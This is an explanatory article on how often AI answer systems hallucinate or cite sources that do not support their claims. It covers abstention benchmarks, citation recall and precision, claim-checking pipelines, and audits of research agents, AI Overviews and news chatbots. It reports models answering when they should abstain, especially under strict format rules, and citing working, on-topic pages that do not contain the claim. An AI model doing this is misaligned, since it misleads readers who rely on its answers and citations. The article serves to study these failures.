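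Models still answer many questions they should decline. On AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable and badly specified questions, GPT-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, and o3 on 44%.

A required output format can make this worse. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 Thinking about charts after removing the images. The model answered anyway 54% of the time, and 88.8% of the time when the prompt imposed strict output rules such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI attributes this to the model putting the instruction ahead of abstaining. The effect isn't universal, since GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the time under both conditions. A developer who extracts facts from documents could easily cause the same problem by asking for a date without allowing the reply "not stated", although OpenAI's test involved missing images rather than missing passages.

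### Conflicts with what the model learned

A model with retrieved text still uses its stored knowledge, and can combine the two within a single phrase. When the system built by Lewis and colleagues wrote the title "The Sun Also Rises", it relied on a particular document only for the first word, because its language model, BART, could complete the title from its weights.

When a retrieved page and the model's memory disagree, the better choice is whichever is more reliable. Suppose the memory is right with probability m and the page with probability r, independently of each other. The chance that they differ and the page is right is r × (1 − m), and the chance that they differ and the memory is right is m × (1 − r). The page is therefore the better choice only if r is greater than m. If pages on some subject are right 80% of the time and the model 90%, the chances are 0.08 for the page and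 0.18 for the memory, so the model should usually rely on its memory. For an obscure fact that the model gets right only 30% of the time, they are 0.56 and 0.06, so it should usually rely on the page.

This would explain why search sometimes makes strong models worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested four models on estimating numerical quantities with and without search, using 25 questions from each of several datasets. Search gave the better estimate in only 39.8% of comparisons. It raised the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet and 77% for Gemini Pro. The error of GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four at this task, fell from 5.5 to 2.6, though that could be due to chance. The test was preliminary, and it asked for estimates, where a page about a slightly different population can make a good guess worse, so it provides little evidence about how search affects answers about names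 and dates.

Retrieved pages can also cause a model to omit things it knows, even when the pages don't contradict them. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, found that search did not significantly improve the results of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One model correctly described the phases of clinical trials with search off but left them out with search on. A patient could not tell from the longer list of sources that the answer had become less complete.

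A model could apply the rule above only if it had values for both m and r. It can estimate m imperfectly, and it can estimate r from clues such as the publisher and the date. Telling the model to always trust the documents is simpler and easier to check. That is probably right for a company's own records but wrong for the open web.

### Evidence overlooked in a long prompt

A model can fail to use the right information even when it is in the prompt. OpenAI's tool can supply up to 128,000 tokens of search material, roughly the length of a novel, and the line about freelancers might be a single sentence in it.

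HalluHard offers some indirect evidence of this, since models often cited a real and suitable source but got its contents wrong. However, the models couldn't open many research papers that were available only as PDFs, so in some cases the evidence was never in the prompt. Fan and colleagues also found that, in the subjects that required citations, hallucinations increased as conversations went on. They attribute this to the models' earlier mistakes, which stay in the prompt. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply turned up again later. In programming, errors became rarer over the conversation because the questions became narrower, so the length of a conversation evidently isn't the only thing that affects the error rate.

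More searching doesn't reliably help either. *TimeSeek* (2026) had models forecast events at several points in time, which gave 50 combinations of model and date. Search improved every model's overall score but made forecasts worse in six of the 50 combinations. Claude did best when it ran between four and seven searches. Harder questions may have prompted more searches, so this is weak evidence for an ideal number of searches.

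Developers have to compromise on how many passages to retrieve, because a small set may not contain the answer and the model may miss it in a large one. OpenAI's guide recommends a small amount of search material for simple lookups and a large amount when the answer may need more detail. To find out which problem caused a wrong answer, a developer can ask the question again with only the relevant passage in the prompt. If the model now consistently gets it right, the other passages were probably the cause.

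## Citing sources and checking each claim against them

A model can have the right passage in its prompt and still write something the passage does not contain. A citation lets the reader compare a sentence with the cited page, but this helps only if the page supports the sentence.

A common way to test whether a page supports a sentence is to put "according to this page" in front of it. The page supports the sentence if a reader who knows the question and the rest of the answer would agree with the result. This test catches changes that are easy to miss. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) questioned three AI tools about 300 documents on US efforts to ban TikTok. Some answers presented a senator's opinion from a hearing, that TikTok is dangerous, as fact. The hearing record supports only the claim that the senator considers it dangerous.

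### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) scores answers on two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if no single citation fully supports the statement but all of its citations together do.

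Take an invented answer of four sentences about a bridge, with five citations:

| Sentence and citations | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. (A, B) | A gives the year. B is about another bridge. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It is 310 metres long and has two lanes. (C, D) | C gives only the length and D only the lanes. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
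| Lorries may cross at any time. (E) | E bars lorries in high winds. | No | 0 of 1 |
| It replaced a ferry. | There is no citation. | No | None |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. Liu and his co-authors combine the two in a harmonic mean called F₁, which here is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.55. Either measure is easy to inflate on its own. An answer that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision, while an answer with one good citation and twenty uncited sentences would have perfect precision but low recall. The ferry sentence may well be true, but it lowers recall because the reader has nowhere to check it. Liu and his co-authors expect a source even for statements as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic".

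Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because researchers score citations by different rules. For the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests for search systems, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues gave half a point for partial support and judged only the first citation in each sentence (*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, 2025). By these rules, the bridge answer has a precision of 1.5/3, or 50%, because A earns one point, C half a point and E none.

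### From the first measurement to research agents

The first large measurement of citation support covered Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. Liu and his co-authors put 1,450 queries to each engine, and 34 annotators checked the answers. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

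Citation precision also fell as perceived usefulness rose, with a correlation of −0.96. A correlation that strong was probably calculated from the averages of the four engines, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and his co-authors suggest that engines that copied closely from web pages had accurate citations but included text that didn't answer the question.

*FActScore* by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that the presence of a citation did not indicate whether a sentence was supported. In biographies written by Perplexity, 36.0% of supported sentences had a citation, as did 37.6% of unsupported ones.

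Since then, companies have built research agents, which search many times and write long reports with citations. Some of their results are much better. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. But on DRACO, a test based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

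Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC report lower figures in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). They tested 14 models as research agents on 130 queries, some from DeepResearch Bench. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
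| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

Links nearly always lead to a working page on the right subject, which reassures readers even when the page doesn't contain the claim. HalluHard showed the same pattern.

The scoring probably makes the last column look worse than it should. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even those the model hadn't meant it to cover. A claim also failed if the judge was uncertain. These rules are strict, but they applied to every model, so they don't explain the large differences between models.

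When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload. Longer research may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced where such errors enter research agents, many of which divide the work among several models. In Nvidia's AI-Q, for example, "searchers" condense web pages, "researchers" write notes from the results, and an "orchestrator" turns the notes into a report. The study compared sentences from each component of three leading open systems with the material that component had received.

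Components that handled one document at a time did best, with mistakes in 0.9–14.9% of sentences. When AI-Q's searchers summarised all the results of a query together, the rate was 62.0%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of its errors were unsupported content, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source that the notes had given. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes raised citation recall by about 5 points without requiring a new model. The study used only 20 research tasks.

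### Splitting an answer into claims

Checking usually has four steps: split the answer into claims, find the relevant passage for each, judge whether the passage supports the claim, and correct or delete unsupported claims. Answers are split into claims because a single sentence can contain several, and sources may support only some of them. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected, a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

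FActScore therefore splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the share that a chosen source supports. With Wikipedia as the source, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search, scored 71.5%. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits answers using instructions based on FActScore's. It then rewrites each claim to make sense alone and checks it against the top three results from each of five Google queries. From the bridge answer, such a system would extract "The bridge is 310 metres long" and "The bridge has two lanes", replacing "it" with the bridge's name.

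Splitting an answer into claims introduces its own errors. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared four extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Depending on the method, between 89.1% and 99.2% of the extracted claims followed from the original text, with SAFE at 96.6%. For some methods, omissions were a bigger problem, because errors in omitted details go unchecked. VeriScore had the most faithful claims but captured only 56.1% of the checkable details, compared with 87.6% for Claimify, the researchers' own method.

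Claims also lose context when they are extracted. For example, one sentence describes John Smith supporting government regulations in a podcast on electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker could reject it because he opposes regulation of something else. When Metropolitansky and Larson restored the missing context, the verdict changed for roughly 12–14% of claims, whichever extraction method was used. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o extracted the claims and did most of the grading.

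It is also unclear how finely to split an answer into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but it could be split further to extract trivial ones such as "California exists". *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that splitting too aggressively removes context, while *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a compound claim passes because the evidence supports part of it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports that the evidence on splitting is mixed and finds no criterion that guarantees the split claims preserve the truth of the original statement.

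The choice affects citation scores too. If one page supports a whole sentence and another supports half of it, sentence-level scoring treats the second citation as redundant. *ALiiCE* (2024) points out that the second page may still be a good source for an atomic claim within the sentence.

### Finding and judging the evidence

Software can check a citation by searching only the cited page, but checking whether a claim is true requires a wider search. If that search misses the evidence, a true claim is easily mistaken for a false one. In an example from Min and her co-authors, annotators marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul* as unsupported because his Wikipedia page didn't mention it, though the page about *Românul* did.

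The checker decides whether a passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. Page E contradicts "Lorries may cross at any time" and provides the correction. If a page never mentions lorries, the checker has reason to keep looking. Many scoring systems, including the one at PwC, give a score of zero both when the source contradicts the claim and when it does not address it.

Having people check whether sources support each claim is slow and expensive. It cost Min and her co-authors about $4 to check one biography, so language models now do most of this work. For the retrieval conference, GPT-4o and trained human assessors labelled 6,742 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a passage, as full, partial or no support. They chose the same label 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, choosing "no support" for 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

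The assessors were sometimes wrong, however. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge a sample of the disagreements, and that person agreed with GPT-4o's label in 51% of cases and with the original assessor's in 31%. Some assessors had missed a statement in the middle of a passage or relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, and it confused police with security specialists. Agreement rose to 72% on other topics, where assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, though some of that increase may be because they deferred to the label.

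Newer studies report closer agreement between models and people, often on simpler decisions. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several recent models agreed with one annotator on 80.4–90.2% of verdicts, about as often as two people agreed with each other (87.8%).

Raw agreement can flatter a judge because some of it happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

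κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the research-agent study by Hirsch and colleagues, GPT-5 mini chose the same label as people for 76% of sentences. The reported kappa of 0.62 implies that they would agree on about 37% by chance. Two human annotators had a kappa of 0.71. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports 0.79–0.88 between GPT-4o mini and the majority of three people on five judgements about citations. On some tasks, then, model judges agree with people almost as much as people agree with each other, but people often disagree about partial support.

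Even an accurate judge raises many false alarms when most claims are supported. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are unsupported and the judge classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It flags 9 of the 10 unsupported claims, but also 9 of the 90 supported ones, so half of its warnings are wrong.

An automatic judge's overall score can be more accurate than its verdicts on individual facts. One of FActScore's judges, based on a small LLaMA model, came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT because it wrongly accepted about as many facts as it wrongly rejected. When ChatGPT was used as the judge, it was more accurate on individual facts, but it accepted too many unsupported ones and so overestimated some of the scores. Automatic judges are therefore safer for comparing systems than for deciding which sentence to delete from a reply.

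A second model isn't a fully independent check. When GPT-4o's judgments differed from the assessors', Llama 3.1's mostly matched GPT-4o's.

Older automatic checks used small entailment models, which classify whether one text follows from another. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) reports that its entailment model could not recognise partial support, so it gave lower precision scores than people did. For arithmetic, software can check claims better than any language model. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which uses a logic solver to check financial claims against filed accounts. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92. Few claims outside finance and mathematics are that easy to turn into formulas.

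### Three designs

The first systems cited sources while they worked. OpenAI built one of them, WebGPT, on GPT-3 (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021). The model used a text-only browser, saved quotations from the pages it visited and wrote its answer from them. Human raters could use the quotations to judge an answer's accuracy without doing their own research, and their ratings guided the model's training.

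DeepMind's GopherCite went further by restricting the model's output so that every quotation matched its source word for word. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) report that raters found 80% of its answers to factual questions both plausible and supported. This rose to 90% when the system declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest. An exact quotation can still be irrelevant. GopherCite also generated its answer before the quotation, so the answer was not necessarily based on the quotation.

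Some current tools, such as Google's NotebookLM, also build citations into the answer. In the TikTok test, 2 of NotebookLM's 15 answers contained unsupported statements, compared with 10 of 25 from ChatGPT and Gemini combined. Hagar and colleagues attribute the difference to NotebookLM's citation-focused design. This is only weak evidence that the design helps, because the sample is tiny, one person did the annotation, and the tools differ in other ways.

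The second design writes the answer first and then looks for sources. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared it with citing while writing, mostly using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but found only 27% of the reference citations. Citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and found 74% of the reference citations. Across all the datasets, human reviewers found every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing.

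For high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written, but their results suggest that timing matters less than search. On FEVER, adding retrieval raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%. Citing afterwards is risky because a search for pages that agree with a finished sentence may find one even when the sentence is false. It also requires a second stage of processing, whereas citing while writing takes a single pass, according to *C²-Cite* (2026).

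Unlike the previous two designs, the one in *RARR* by Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) revises sentences that turn out to be wrong. A language model writes questions about a finished text, searches Google for each one, and compares the answer implied by the text with the answer implied by the evidence. If they disagree, the model edits the text, changing as little as possible.

In one of the examples used to instruct the model, the draft says that air switches between the nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. The retrieved article reports an average of about two hours, so the revision changes the number to match. But the revised sentence still mentions sleep, which the quoted passage does not, so that detail remains unsupported.

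RARR raised the share of text that its sources supported by up to 13 percentage points while changing 10–20% of the wording. Gao and colleagues measured both because an editor could otherwise get a perfect support score by replacing the answer with any page it had found. RARR leaves a claim unchanged when the evidence doesn't address it. A stricter system would delete such claims, but with a judge whose warnings are wrong half the time, half of the claims it deleted would be good.

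The designs can be combined, and results from research agents support combining them. If a system keeps the original passage attached to each claim as it writes, a later checker has much less to search through.

### Support and truth

The main objection to checking claims against sources is that a supported claim can still be false. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite false answers, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Another of its answers was that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, which is true in the novel *Fahrenheit 451* but not in reality.

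The questions were chosen to elicit errors, so the gap should be much smaller in ordinary use. WebGPT, which also relied on quotations, gave true answers to 75% of TruthfulQA's questions. Evidently, a system that cites sources can avoid GopherCite's result, but citing them doesn't guarantee that it will.

Reference works contain errors too. Min and her co-authors examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found one that came from a mistake in Wikipedia, which said a film had won its director several awards when he had won only one. This sample is a poor measure of how often errors come from the source. FActScore treats Wikipedia as correct, so a false claim copied faithfully from it would normally count as supported and be left out.

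A support check also misses what an answer leaves out, as in the one-sided summary of the valerin trials. Menick and colleagues suggest that an opposing model could help catch such omissions by looking for evidence against the claim.

A reader can find and correct an error that has a source, which is the best reply to the objection. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening time and cites the museum's page, the reader can see that the page dates from 2019 and look for a newer one. If the museum then updates the page, later answers that retrieve it should improve. When a model produces the wrong time from its weights, the reader has no source to check and the museum has no page to correct.

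Readers can check a claim against its source only if the citation leads to the passage that supports it. When the cited page doesn't contain the claim, as happened for at least a fifth of the claims in the PwC test, readers can't tell whether the source is wrong or the model misread it. The page also has to stay online and keep its contents, and readers have to open it.

Checking an answer against its cited page won't reveal an error that the answer copied from that page. The reader needs a second, independent source, and ten sites that copied the same press release count as one source. Sometimes no such source exists. GopherCite's developers point out that if nobody has published a page explaining that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, a system that must quote its evidence has nothing to quote for the true answer.

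## How often current answer systems are wrong

Published error rates for AI answers range from about 2% to more than 60%. They vary in large part because researchers ask different questions and define errors differently, so two very different rates can both be accurate. Closed-book tests are the easiest to interpret because each question has a known answer.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

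Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a closed-book test of difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. A second language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

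The company reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. The rate therefore measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or answering in part, on the questions it did not answer correctly. The share of all questions with a wrong answer is

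(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model in April 2026, and a hallucination rate of 86%, which is the share of the remaining 43% of questions that it answered wrongly. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly (0.43 × 0.86), and gave a partial answer or none to the other 6 or so. That error rate is high, but reading 86% as the share of all replies that were false would more than double it.

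Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* contains this mistake. It reports 1.51 false answers for every correct one, apparently by dividing 86 by 57. The correct figure is 37/57, or about 0.65.

The same article from Artificial Analysis lists much lower rates for two competitors, 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It doesn't give their accuracy, but neither can be higher than GPT-5.5's 57%, so Opus answered at least 15% of all the questions wrongly and Gemini at least 21%. The models may therefore differ less in how many false answers they give than in their rates.

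### Results from late 2026

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with a harder version. According to Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company dropped old questions that most models had learned to answer, along with the 600 it had published, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. There is little sign that developers have trained on the questions published for the new version. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

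Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so 12% of its answers were wrong. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, must be about 57%.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
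|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, which the results page rounds to 4% and Voss (2026) gives as 4.2% in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. Voss says the model hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, which repeats the confusion over the denominator, though here the mistake overstates the model's error rate by a few points at most. The article also implies that Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, it answered at most 0.55 × 0.042, or about 2.3%, of all questions wrongly, and at least 95% of its full answers were right.

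Carbon achieves this by leaving many questions unanswered. No model outside the Fable 5.2 family scored above 77% for accuracy, so Carbon gave a partial answer or none to between a fifth and a half of the questions. Whether that is better than Fable 5.2's record depends on how much harm a false answer does. If Carbon's accuracy is only 45%, Fable 5.2 is more useful unless a false answer does at least 3.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If Carbon's accuracy is higher, false answers don't have to be as harmful for Carbon to be the better choice.

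A model can have a low rate without knowing much. For example, the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it is small enough to run on a phone.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines, it would give no more false answers than before, but its rate would rise from 57% to 60% because the denominator would shrink. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall Intelligence Index and the avoidance of hallucination, measured by this rate, a weight of 5%, so the extra knowledge would slightly lower the model's overall score. Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream leaderboards to reward abstention, and this one now does. Penalizing the share of all questions answered wrongly would also reward abstention, but without lowering a model's score for learning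 more answers.

### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

Closed-book tests measure how a model answers without sources, but most people get generated answers from systems that read web pages first. Google reports that more than two billion people see its AI Overviews, and has written that the overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested that claim on a large scale in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

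Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their software took the trending US searches in 19 categories from Google Trends and searched Google for them in a fresh browser with no search history. Of 55,393 queries, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview. Google showed one for 64.7% of queries worded as questions and 9.5% of the rest. The software saved each overview and the text of its cited pages, a median of eight per overview. It left out social media and video sites, which are hard to collect automatically.

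A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split the overviews into atomic claims. For each overview, it received the claims and the full text of all the saved pages and gave each claim one of five labels. The researchers got verdicts on 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

| Label | Share of claims | Example of a claim and what the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A page reports exactly that. |
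| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end at about 10:30 p.m. The pages give the start and the usual length. |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024. One page gives 2023 and another 2024. |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. A page explains that it loops around without entering orbit. |
| Omitted | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival. No cited page mentions AXS. |

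The first two labels count as support, so the cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 4.1% contradicted a cited page or concerned a point the pages disagreed on. The remaining 7.0% were labeled "omitted", meaning that the retrieved text did not address them.

The audit measured whether sources supported each claim, not whether the claim was true, so the 11.0% of claims without support is not an estimate of how much of an AI Overview is false. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets, for example, even though that claim lacked support.

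Unsupported claims were unevenly spread across overviews. With about 13 claims per overview and 11% of them unsupported, a random spread would leave only about a quarter of overviews with no unsupported claims, but 41.9% had none. In 2.7% of overviews, fewer than half of the claims were supported, and 64 overviews had no supported claims.

### How far to trust the 11%

Two annotators checked both of the model's steps by hand. In 100 overviews, they found fault with only 24 of the 1,379 claims the model had extracted. But it had missed 273 facts, about one in six, so any errors in those do not appear in the results.

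For the second step, the annotators examined 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. They agreed with all 60 of the ambiguous, incorrect and omitted verdicts, and the two mistaken verdicts were too generous. This is good evidence that Grok was right to flag the claims it did. It is weaker evidence about how many others it should have flagged, because only 20 "clear" verdicts represent 85% of all the claims. If one in 20 of those claims lacked support, the total would rise from 11% to about 15%. The annotators also worked from the pages that Grok had matched to each claim, so they could have overlooked the same passages it did.

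The figure could also be too high, because some claims may have come from Facebook posts or YouTube videos that the software never collected. Xu and colleagues found that about 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims were in overviews that cited at least one such source. If those sources supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, since it also counts claims as supported when another cited page contradicts them.

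Weather searches caused a different kind of false alarm. Google gets temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the numbers had often changed by the time the software read the cited weather page. For this reason, the software found support for only 48% of claims in the climate category. The category supplied just 128 of the overviews, so it barely affects the total.

The audit passed a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page. A reader who clicks only the nearest link will therefore fail to find the evidence more often than the audit found claims unsupported.

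The sample also has limits, since just over half of the queries were about sport, and trending searches tend to concern recent events that many sites have covered. When the same search produced an overview on two dates, the two versions had identical wording in only 0.06% of cases and shared few cited pages. Giving each distinct query equal weight still left the share of supported claims almost unchanged, at 89.1%.

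### Good sources and unsupported claims

The audit suggests that citing better pages would do little to reduce unsupported claims, because AI Overviews already cite relatively credible sites. Xu and colleagues scored each site from 0 to 1 with a credibility index that combines expert and public ratings. Sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same page. The cited sites scored higher partly because Google's overviews link to much less social media, which made up 14% of their links and 41% of the ordinary results.

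Earlier work by Aral and colleagues found the opposite, that AI Overviews draw on less credible sites than ordinary search. The result depends on which credibility index is used. The overviews scored better on two indexes based on ratings, but both had been used to build the combined index, so they were not independent checks. Another index, which infers reliability from the links between news sites, showed no significant difference.

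Whichever index is right, source quality and claim support were largely independent. Average source credibility ranged from 0.54 for beauty and fashion to 0.77 for science. Excluding searches for live information, between 86% and 95% of claims were supported in 18 of the 19 categories, with health the highest at 94.8%. These errors seem to enter mostly when the model writes the overview, after it has the pages. For example, a model can turn a loop around the Moon into an orbit whether the page comes from NASA or a blog.

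So readers also can't assume that an answer represents its sources accurately just because those sources are reputable.

### Tests on news and elections

Journalists have tested chatbots and AI search engines on news, with worse results. In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search engines. They took passages from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked each engine for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. For every passage they chose, an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

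The engines still got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity got the fewest wrong (37%) and Grok 3 the most (94%). The two researchers had tested ChatGPT's search function in 2024, and Xu and colleagues cite that test as showing confident misattribution in most cases.

People rarely ask a system to trace a passage to its source, and a system that does this badly can still answer news questions well. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested ordinary news questions in a study published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details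 and outdated information, affected 20%.

The 20% figure is closer to what most people would call a wrong answer, but it depends on which mistakes the journalists thought mattered. They also had a professional interest in how chatbots use their work.

Before the US elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. NPR reported that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or out of date. Claude answered wrongly about a third of the time, Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been switched off, but the nonprofit reported similar results from the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

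A 14% error rate is more worrying for these questions than for film trivia. A voter who gets the wrong deadline may miss the chance to vote, and election offices publish the correct date, so answer systems rarely need to guess.

### Why the percentages differ

The table puts the main results together. Each row counts something different.

| Test | Date of the answers | What counts as an error | Result |
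|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | A wrong answer | 37% of questions |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | A wrong answer | 12% of questions |
| AI Overviews audit | March–April 2026 | A claim that the cited pages don't support | 11% of claims |
| Tow Center | Early 2025 | A wrongly identified article | Over 60% of queries |
| BBC and EBU | Mid-2025 | A significant problem of any kind | 45% of answers |
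| Voting questions | October 2026 | A wrong or outdated answer | 14% of answers |

The choice of questions probably matters most. Artificial Analysis removes questions once most models can answer them, so its test will always make models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions. HalluHard also uses subjects chosen to trip models up. By contrast, Google shows AI Overviews only when its systems have high confidence in the result, so the overviews it withholds can't count as errors, whereas a chatbot has to reply to whatever the user types. Simpler tasks also give lower error rates. Voss quotes rates of between 3.3% and 7% for three models that only had to summarise a document they were given.

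Web access can greatly change a result, as it did for GPT-5-thinking on SimpleQA, but people often overlook this when they compare studies. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, showed the EBU's 45% alongside hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis and described the Artificial Analysis rates as what users encounter in real deployments. Those rates come from hard questions that the models had to answer without searching, which is not how most people use a chatbot that has a search tool.

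Then there is the unit. A rate per claim is nearly always much lower than a rate per answer. If each claim is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. The AI Overviews audit shows the same effect: 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim. Both figures are accurate, so a company that wants to look good can report the first and a critic can report the second.

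Definitions of error vary just as much. An answer with every fact right could fail the BBC and EBU test because of its sourcing, and a true claim could fail the AI Overviews audit because its evidence was on a page that the overview didn't cite. The 12.5% that Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam reported for searches about 15-minute cities refers to overviews with false balance. Every sentence in such an overview might be accurate (for example, "some people believe that…"), so a claim-by-claim check could find nothing wrong.

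The systems that the Tow Center tested in early 2025 have all been replaced, some several times, so quoting its results as a current error rate would be a mistake. The results remain useful as a record of how those search engines failed.

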